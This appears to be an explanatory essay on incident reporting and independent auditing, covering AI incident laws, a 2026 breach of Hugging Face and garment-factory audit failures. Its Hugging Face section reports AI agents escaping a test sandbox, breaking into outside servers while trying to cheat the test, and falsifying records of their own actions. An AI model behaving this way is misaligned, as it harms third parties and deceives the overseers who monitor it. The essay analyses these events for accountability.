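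NASA's system can't show how often anything goes wrong, because people choose whether to report. Slides on NHS reporting from a BMJ forum (2024) note the same limit and warn against using imperfect incident data for purposes it doesn't fit. NASA also can't make anyone fix a problem; it can only alert the people who can. The system would suit a hospital less well than an airline, because someone on the ward has to know specific details, such as which cupboard holds the confusing boxes.

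### Who controls reports about AI

AI has several reporting systems, which differ in who files the reports and who decides what they mean.

| System | Who may file | Who classifies | Who may read | Who may be punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Its editors | Everyone | Nobody |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | Software | Everyone | Nobody |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | The system's provider | The provider at first, then a national authority | Authorities | The provider |
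| California's SB 53 | The developer must; the public may | The developer at first, then a state office | State officials, and others they choose to tell | The developer, for failing to report |

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit an account of harm or near harm, usually a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents. AI developers control neither, so they can't quietly reclassify an entry. But both depend on events that are already public, and an event inside a company's own test systems may never become public.

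The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty has no track record because the Act's rules for high-risk systems have been postponed until at least December 2027. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

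California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

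The definition leaves out a great deal. As the California Legislature wrote the law, an incident counts if it falls into one of four categories:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
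- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

So if a thief copies the weights of a company's best model and nobody gets hurt, this part of the law does not require the company to tell the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. They object that if companies had to report only mass harm, the reports would mostly cover what the government already knew.

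### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for a way to cheat on the test.

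According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. The public therefore first heard of the breach from the victim, and no incident report to a government played any part.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law, SB 53, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law at all.

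Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but less certain view in July. Only the deception category could apply, since nobody had died or been injured. The law requires the breach to fall outside the purpose of the test, and they thought it arguably did. But it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and even harder to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

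Some of the missing evidence arrived sixteen days after the hearing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the records examined. This makes it much easier to argue that there was deception, though the question about catastrophic risk remains. It also shows the problem with the rule, which is that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it must report, and outside researchers took weeks to find that out.

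### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Demands for an independent investigation came quickly. In a July letter, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for one, with outside auditors, to establish how the breach happened and whether safeguards and reporting mechanisms had been adequate. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* lists the signatories, who came from at least eleven organisations. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, separately urged Congress to investigate. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and to release the details.

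OpenAI did invite outsiders in. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit the researchers valued at about $400,000.

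They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced some decisions in the drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator will always face this pressure if the company can choose not to invite her back, however honest she is.

To its credit, OpenAI did several things that a company bent on hiding the breach would not have done. It first offered the researchers two days of access and extended this twice when they asked for more. It gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The researchers state that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also published its own 37-page account the same day, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

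But the limits determined which questions got answered. The public now knows a lot about what the agents did and much less about what people at OpenAI knew in May and June and how they responded. The NHS reports have the same weakness when they describe a doctor's mistake in detail but leave out who trained him.

Public officials have tried to obtain the rest. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In a letter published by his office, Rep. Casar of Texas told OpenAI that its 31 August reply was insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. California's attorney general went further and issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A subpoena doesn't depend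 on the company's goodwill, so it comes closest to what was requested in the July letters.

OpenAI's control over the scope of the outside investigation and its refusal to give a congressman the logs are both documented. The company has therefore withheld some information, at least for a time. This is not yet evidence of capture, because the logs may contain dangerous technical details, the attorney general may still get them, and nobody has shown that they would reveal misconduct.

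Since the breach, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Reuters linked OpenAI to a German website that agents had hijacked in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents either. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but nobody outside the companies knows how many more there were.

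### Blaming the user

When an AI system does harm, its developer can often blame misuse. Suppose a customer asks an agent to look for security holes in her company's website, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's server. The developer could report that the model exceeded its instructions, which would be a reason to change the model, or that the customer breached the terms of use by running an unauthorised attack, which would be a reason to close her account. A developer that writes the report itself could choose the second description every time, which would make its models look safe.

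Developers have used this argument in court. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, and the company answered that his misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. Defendants are entitled to make that case, and OpenAI made it as a legal defence rather than in an incident record. The breach at Hugging Face doesn't test the idea, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and had no user to blame. Capture by this route has therefore been argued but not demonstrated. Cooper and colleagues give some reason to expect it, since they found that reporters who blamed a person nearly always blamed someone else.

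### Employees who speak up

Reports can also expose the people who make them. SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the employee has accused. But if only four engineers saw a test go wrong, an accurate report will narrow the search to those four, and an unhappy manager may guess the author from the writing style.

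The law bans retaliation, and once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also report directly to the attorney general. However, this section of the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among the bill's amendments, so a contractor who runs safety tests has less protection than an employee who does the same work.

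None of the reporting on the 2026 breaches describes a developer using an incident report to find a critic, so the case for this form of redirection also rests on argument rather than a documented example. Threats such as "I'm going to Datix you" make it more believable, but those come mostly from colleagues, while here the employer would be searching for the critic.

### The case for confidentiality

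The public can't request the incident reports that developers file under SB 53, or employees' reports to the state. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents that is anonymised and combined, and omits anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers also dropped a plan to make developers publish their risk assessments for models used internally. Developers now send the state confidential summaries instead.

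Some of this secrecy is sensible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and publishing such a flaw before anyone has fixed it would help the next attacker. The legislature gave this kind of danger as its reason for the exemption. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. Arnold and Llerena want much wider reporting duties, along with clear confidentiality rules. They note that, under voluntary reporting, a company that shares information attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't, and that badly designed rules could lead companies to look less hard for problems.

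NASA's system is often the model for this argument, but it withholds less than California's does. NASA removes the pilot's name and publishes the pilot's account, so other pilots can learn from it. California withholds both the company's name and the account, and will publish totals instead. If the 2026 summary contained only a count, such as two reported incidents of deception, other developers could learn almost nothing from it.

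Copying NASA would be hard, though, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a few companies large enough to fall under the law's main duties. Everyone would recognise a story about agents that escaped from a hacking test and attacked a platform for AI models, even if the state removed the names. California could instead wait until the developer had fixed the flaw, then publish the account with the company's name but without the technical details. Companies would be somewhat less candid, but because the law requires them to report, they have less choice about candour than pilots do.

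It is too early to say whether the secrecy protects developers from criticism they deserve, because the first summary isn't due until January and the state may have received few reports or none. State officials can already pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law doesn't require them to, and the public would have no way of knowing if they didn't.

The law may soon change. OpenAI, which once opposed it, has asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt, with a brief notice at first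 and the details once the danger has passed. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. Such a rule would have prevented OpenAI from keeping the weeks before the attack off limits.

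## Factory audits paid for by the audited

Outside auditors can ask questions that an employee might be afraid to raise, but AI companies often choose and pay the auditors themselves. Clothing factories often do the same, and have done so for much longer.

In the 1990s, after news reports about sweatshops, Western retailers wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers, and an industry of "social auditors" grew up to check whether suppliers followed them. An audit lasts a few days, during which the auditors read the factory's wage and hour records, walk through the building to check things like emergency exits, and interview managers and some workers (Terwindt and Saage-Maass, 2016, *Liability of Social Auditors in the Textile Industry*). The factory is the overseen party and its workers are the protected party. The retailer acts as overseer, but it also wants cheap clothes delivered on time.

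### A certificate in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that mostly made cheap jeans for the German discount chain KiK. Three weeks earlier the Italian firm RINA had awarded the factory an SA8000 certificate, which covers safety, wages, working hours and child labour.

Social Accountability International (SAI), the New York non-profit that created the SA8000 standard, leaves inspections to firms that an affiliate licenses. One of these firms, RINA, had passed its work in Pakistan to a local company, RI&CA, and had never visited the Karachi factory itself. According to The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012), RINA supervised RI&CA by telephone and at meetings outside the country.

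The factory's owners requested the audit. Pakistan's government offered factories up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards an audit, but paid the full amount only if the factory passed. In 2011 SAI advised the three firms accredited to inspect in Pakistan to stop taking this money unless they could show they were impartial. Two stopped, but RINA's partner continued. The New York Times does not report whether Ali Enterprises used the subsidy.

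RI&CA's inspections led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012. Bureau Veritas, a larger firm, awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long. British monitors who checked on inspectors in Pakistan found this suspicious and told SAI, whose affiliate increased its oversight but did nothing more. These figures alone don't show that RI&CA was less strict, because they leave out the factories that each firm failed. A firm that inspects five times as many factories will issue five times as many certificates even if it is just as strict.

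### What the inspectors missed

RI&CA's inspectors spent ten days at the factory, finishing on 5 July. Kamal quotes their report in *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*: "Primary exits and emergency exits are kept unlocked while employees are inside".

Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, visited that same July for a European clothing company that was considering the factory. He found a locked fire exit, as he had in 2010 and 2011. Managers showed him forms in which employees confirmed that they had received safety training, but the employees told him they had never received any training or signed the forms.

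After the fire, federal investigators found that the factory had no fire alarms, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. The two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and the windows had grilles. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. This is possible for the exits, since a manager can lock a door quickly, although Shaikh found one locked within weeks of RI&CA's visit. The claim is much harder to believe for the fire alarms. RINA also points out that the accreditation body later tightened the standard's fire safety rules, so the old rules may have been part of the problem. The full audit report would help settle the matter, but RINA says it cannot release the report for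 legal reasons.

KiK had itself paid the American company UL to inspect the factory four times between 2007 and 2011, and only the first report mentioned a failure to meet fire safety requirements. So an audit isn't necessarily reliable just because the customer pays for it instead of the factory. Shaikh was also working for a customer, but that customer had not yet placed an order and could easily go elsewhere. A retailer that already depends on a supplier has less reason to want problems reported. That may explain why Shaikh's findings differed from UL's, though one factory is not enough evidence to establish it.

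### Who relied on the certificate

Shaikh says that when he confronted the owners about the problems he found, they replied that they had SA8000 certification and didn't care whether he passed them. RINA didn't issue the certificate until August, after his last visit, so either the owners were claiming it early or he misremembers.

After the fire, the owners faced murder charges, and their lawyer cited the certificate as proof that they had run "a state-of-the-art factory". In a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK also cited the certificate, along with its own audits, and said that it had placed its orders in good faith. But KiK had been buying from the factory since 2007, so a certificate issued three weeks before the fire can't have influenced many of those orders.

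The evidence shows that the assurance was false, but nobody has established why RI&CA passed the factory. Corruption, carelessness and deception by the managers are all possible.

A theory of arson replaced the murder case against the owners. In 2020 a court sentenced two men to death for setting the fire, and a higher court upheld the sentences in 2023 (Dawn, *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case*). Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted both men on 10 June 2026, giving them the benefit of the doubt (Aaj News, *SC acquits two death-row convicts in Baldia Town factory fire case*, 2026). Four days later, unions and victims demanded a new investigation and blamed the owners and state institutions (Geo News, *Labour unions, victims demand fresh probe into Baldia factory fire*, 2026). Whether the fire was arson matters much less for judging the audit than for a murder trial, since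 many workers died because they couldn't get out.

### The auditors' defence

RINA (2014) argues that people expect too much of an audit, since a certifier cannot verify what a factory does from day to day and its assessment is no substitute for enforcing local safety laws. This is fair up to a point, because whoever locked a factory's doors is primarily responsible for them being locked. But state labour inspection in Pakistan and Bangladesh was poor or absent, and Terwindt and Saage-Maass argue that private audits made this worse by taking pressure off governments to inspect factories themselves.

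The argument about scope is stronger for Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed five garment factories. It collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 people and injuring about 2,500. Two auditing firms, TÜV Rheinland and Bureau Veritas, had audited factories there in the months before. A social auditor checks working conditions and doesn't calculate whether the pillars can carry the floors, so an honest and competent auditor could do everything in the contract and still miss the danger. But a shopper who hears that a factory has passed its audit will probably assume that the building is safe, so the audit can give false assurance.

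Auditors also point out, correctly, that factories deceive them. A supervisor at Ali Enterprises said managers put up first-aid boxes before inspectors arrived and put them away afterwards. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors or lose their jobs. Terwindt and Saage-Maass cite a 2010 Fair Labor Association report that found fake wage records at 40% of suppliers.

Auditors can make deceit harder by questioning workers. The Fair Wear Foundation, which involves trade unions, interviews workers away from the factory before its visit. Even at Ali Enterprises, Shaikh exposed the fake training forms by asking employees about them. According to a study that Terwindt and Saage-Maass cite, Fair Wear's reports seem to describe factories reliably, but the scheme has not been able to improve working conditions on its own.

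An accurate audit is no use if nobody acts on it. Auditors had warned about poor fire safety at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh, but nobody fixed the problems, and in November 2012 a fire there killed 112 people.

### Claims against the auditors

Lawyers for the Karachi families reported RINA to Italian prosecutors in 2014, and the prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* by ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organisation that supported the families. In 2015 the lawyers asked RINA for mediation on behalf of 180 families, but the talks ended after one meeting because RINA refused to pay any compensation.

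In 2018 the families and several labour groups complained to the Italian National Contact Point, a government office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It can mediate and make recommendations but cannot force anyone to pay. According to the OECD's summary, RINA denied breaking the guidelines and said it had followed the accreditation rules.

The proposed settlement would have required RINA to pay $400,000, or roughly $1,500 for each person killed, and to improve its checks on risk and conflicts of interest. The complainants signed in March 2020, but RINA refused, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. In December the office recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without admitting liability. It could not publish the conciliator's report because RINA did not agree, according to the Italian National Contact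 Point's *Italy* (2020).

Survivors of Rana Plaza and relatives of the dead also sued the Canadian retailer Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario. A judge dismissed the case in 2017, and Ontario's appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2018. The courts held that the companies owed the factory's workers no duty of care and that most of the claims were filed too late under Bangladeshi law. Families from Karachi who sued KiK in Germany lost in 2019, also because they had filed too late.

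ECCHR complains that certificates generate a lot of trust "while incurring almost no legal risk". An auditor can still lose business. In December 2012, SAI announced that RINA would no longer issue SA8000 certificates in Pakistan, but by then RI&CA had been certifying factories for five years.

### When hiding a fault pays

The economist Jean Tirole explained why an overseer can't simply trust the inspector it sends. His 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which he developed into a well-known article the next year, describes a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent. In his example, the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty.

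An engineer who gets a fixed wage from the principal and nothing from anyone else has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly reward him, both do better by hiding some of the faults and sharing the gain. In the most extreme version of the model, his reports become worthless and the principal would be better off not hiring him.

A factory could secretly reward its auditor with the prospect of more work next year instead of money. Tirole argues that long relationships make such deals easier to keep.

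A simplified version of the model shows when an auditor will report honestly. Suppose he has found a fault that should fail a factory. A false pass would be worth D to the factory, and a share k of that can reach him as a bribe, a higher fee or future work. If he hides the fault, there is a chance q that somebody will catch him, and he then pays a penalty F. If he reports it, he earns a reward r. Hiding the fault is worth kD − qF to him on average, so he reports honestly if

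r + qF ≥ kD

If a false pass would save the factory D = $10,000 in repairs and k = 0.6, the factory can offer the auditor up to kD = $6,000. With a penalty of F = $20,000 and a 5% chance of detection, his expected penalty is only $1,000, so he needs a reward of $5,000 to report honestly. If the chance is 40%, the expected penalty is $8,000 and he needs no reward. The break-even point is 30%, where the expected penalty equals the factory's maximum offer.

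An auditor paid $5,000 for each fault he finds may start inventing them. It may be better to reduce k by preventing the factory from choosing, dismissing or rehiring its auditor, which would leave it fewer ways to reward him. With k = 0.1, the factory could offer only $1,000, and even a 5% chance of detection would cancel that out.

The model applies only when the auditor knows about the fault, so it doesn't cover an auditor whom the managers have fooled or one who never looked. It also doesn't give the values of k and q in practice, but an experiment in India changed both.

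### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times, measures pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

To keep audits honest, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to revoke its licence for false reports. For their experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) talked to regulators, auditors and factories, who all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant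 would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The other half carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
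- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

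Towards the end, the researchers also arranged back-checks at some factories in the ordinary system. Auditors there had no warning, and the regulator never saw the results.

For particulates (soot and dust from a boiler's chimney), auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors also placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. A reading just under the limit attracts less suspicion than a very low one.

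Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings in the ordinary system were within the limit, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while only 14% of back-check readings fell in that range.

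Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. The new system is therefore unlikely to have simply attracted more honest auditors.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured pollution in both groups about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

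The overall effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 0.5% of readings, the effect fell to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top 1% reduced it to 0.11. They believe the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had bad records and high readings for other pollutants too. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories seem to have cleaned up the most, but not enough to comply.

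### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. In the model, random assignment and central payment reduce k, back-checks raise q, and the bonus for accuracy partly substitutes for r. Unlike a reward for adverse findings, the bonus gives an auditor no reason to invent faults, since a made-up reading won't match the back-check. The higher fee may also have given auditors more to lose if the regulator took away their licence.

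When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the ordinary one. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, though, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. The bonus also can't explain the whole difference between the systems, because auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start of the first year, when there was no bonus or stated penalty for bad work.

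The researchers doubt any of the parts would work well alone. A factory that can still choose its auditor will prefer a lenient one, no matter who pays the fee. An assigned auditor who knows nobody will check his readings can still take a bribe.

The results also may not hold where the regulator is weaker. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories in the study at least once, so an accurate report could have serious consequences for a polluter. In Karachi, failing the SA8000 audit would have denied the factory a certificate, and perhaps some customers, but would not have forced it to unlock its doors.

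The ordinary system, in which factories pay their own auditors, is among the best evidence of false assurance anywhere, because someone measured the same pollution again. Yet the factories don't seem to have valued their clean reports much, since industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed them up. The reports satisfied the law, but they can't have greatly reassured people who already distrusted them.

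### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing companies and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered over 1,600 factories. Walmart and Gap did not join and helped set up a separate scheme.

The Accord changed who controlled the inspections. The clothing companies paid for them through a common fund, each according to how much it bought from Bangladesh, and the Accord hired the engineers, so neither a factory nor a single retailer could shop around for a lenient inspector. Unions and companies held equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the scheme, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. UNI, one of the two global union federations that signed, had recently quit SAI's board because it considered the certification system ineffective.

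The Accord published its findings for each factory, so workers and journalists could read about the dangers in a particular building and check whether anyone had dealt with them. RINA, by contrast, has never released its report on Ali Enterprises.

The companies also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs that inspectors found necessary, and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. The unions could take a company to binding arbitration if it broke the agreement. They brought two cases, and both companies settled, one for $2.3 million. A company therefore risked a claim for damages if it ignored the Accord's engineers, whereas everyone could ignore the auditors' warning at Tazreen.

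The engineers found more than 80,000 safety problems in their first inspections of about 1,100 factories, and recommended that some factories stop production at once. By the time the agreement expired in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of these problems. Many repairs were years late, and a much smaller share of factories had finished all their repairs.

These are the Accord's own figures, although its published reports make them easier to check than most. There was no control group, and the government and the scheme that Walmart joined were inspecting factories at the same time. Bangladesh has not had another factory disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza, but this is weak evidence because such disasters are rare. The repairs are better evidence, since replacing a locked gate with a fire door makes a factory safer.

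The Accord also had an easier task than a social audit, because it covered fire, electrical and structural safety, which engineers can measure. Its methods might work less well for problems like sexual harassment, which workers often report only to someone they have come to trust.

Factory owners and the government of Bangladesh resented foreign control of the inspections, and in 2020 the Accord handed the inspections to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council. Factory owners sit on its board with clothing companies and unions. This gives the owners a share in running the inspections of their factories, which they did not have under the original Accord, but it doesn't show that inspections have become more lenient.

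Pakistan had nothing like the Accord until 2023, when companies and unions extended its model there. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Pakistan Safety Report* (2019) had judged the country's garment factories just as unsafe as they were at the time of the Karachi fire.

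## Outside audits of AI developers

An AI developer that wants an outside opinion of a new model usually picks the evaluator itself, as a clothing factory picks its auditor. To test whether the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, for example, the evaluator builds a copy of a hospital network, gives the model hacking tools and tells it to get in. She runs the test many times, improves the tools in case they were the reason the model failed, and reads the logs to see whether it got stuck or held back on purpose. Then she turns on the model's safeguards and tries to get around them by rephrasing her requests.

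This kind of test measures a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the word "audit" more broadly, to mean that outsiders also check whether the developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. The paper points out that tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But an outside evaluator may see only what the developer shows her.

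### What an evaluator needs

To test a model's hacking ability, an evaluator needs a version with weakened safeguards. Otherwise the model will refuse tasks such as attacking a hospital, and the evaluator will learn more about its refusals than about what it could do for someone who got past them. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reports that American government evaluators get access to such versions. A private evaluator gets one only if the developer agrees.

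An auditor also needs time, because people get more out of a model as they learn how to work with it. The nonprofit METR said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with only simple software around it. A rushed test tends to make a model look less capable than it is, which suits a developer that wants to release it.

Auditors cannot learn some things by testing a model, such as how the developer trained it and what the developer's own staff found. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. This made it easier for METR to judge whether the model was hiding its abilities. OpenAI was less open about itself in the Hugging Face investigation, where it kept its own inquiry out of scope.

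Finally, evaluators have to be able to publish what they find. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report on GPT-5 because the company had shared sensitive information about the model. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website. Lawyers may have good reasons to check a report for trade secrets, but a communications department's job is to protect the company's reputation. Nobody has shown that OpenAI removed anything unwelcome, but readers of the report cannot check.

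Readers know about these limits only because METR disclosed them. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR's disclosure does not show that it is less independent than an evaluator that discloses nothing.

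Developers do need some control over what becomes public, because an audit report could help someone get around a safeguard or steal the model. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and publish a redacted version, but give it no say over the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases regulators, would read the full report.

### Audit-washing

People who study algorithms call it "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a weak or narrow audit is used to make a system look better than it is. The term is older than most of these evaluators.

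The best-known example involves HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants in video interviews. In January 2021 it announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it covered only one use, a test for early-career applicants. It had not examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked the company for.

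The auditor may have done everything in the contract properly. HireVue's announcement gave false assurance because it led people to believe the audit had covered more than it had. Rana Plaza had a similar gap, because nobody had asked for building inspections. An honest auditor can't prevent this unless she is free to contradict her client in public.

In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that inadequate audits could hide the problems they were supposed to reveal. They argued that a requirement to audit an algorithm means little until somebody decides who will do it, what it will cover and what standard the auditor will apply. Four years later, critics made almost the same complaint about the White House's agreement with AI developers.

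### What twelve developers promised

Developers' safety frameworks are an obvious place to promise evaluators the access and freedom they need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

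One criterion asked whether the developer had committed to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All twelve scored zero.

They did somewhat better on a separate criterion about external audits:

| Developer | Score | What its framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly annual outside reviews, limited to whether it follows its procedures |
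| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems or provoke bad behaviour |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% each | Mentions of outside expertise or review, with no commitment to an independent audit |

Anthropic's framework stated that its reviews would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor working on those terms could confirm that the company had written a report on a model's dangers and sent it to the right people, but would not have to judge whether the report was correct. Checking this is legitimate, and Anthropic was open about the limit, but a customer who hears that Anthropic has passed an outside review could easily think the auditor had also checked the report's conclusions.

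Outside involvement was often optional too. OpenAI, for example, would work with third parties to evaluate its safeguards if it considered this necessary and high-quality testing was available. A developer can comply with that kind of clause without ever using an outside evaluator.

These scores deserve some caution. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, and they based the criteria on an earlier proposal whose lead author was one of the six. A developer with a different idea of good risk management would score badly. The researchers also graded only what companies had written down, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. A company that scored zero for non-interference may never have interfered with an evaluator's report. But none of the twelve that scored zero had promised in writing not to, so evaluators have little to point to when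 a developer asks them to soften a finding.

Several developers have since revised their frameworks, so the scores describe 2025 and may not hold today.

### The White House accord

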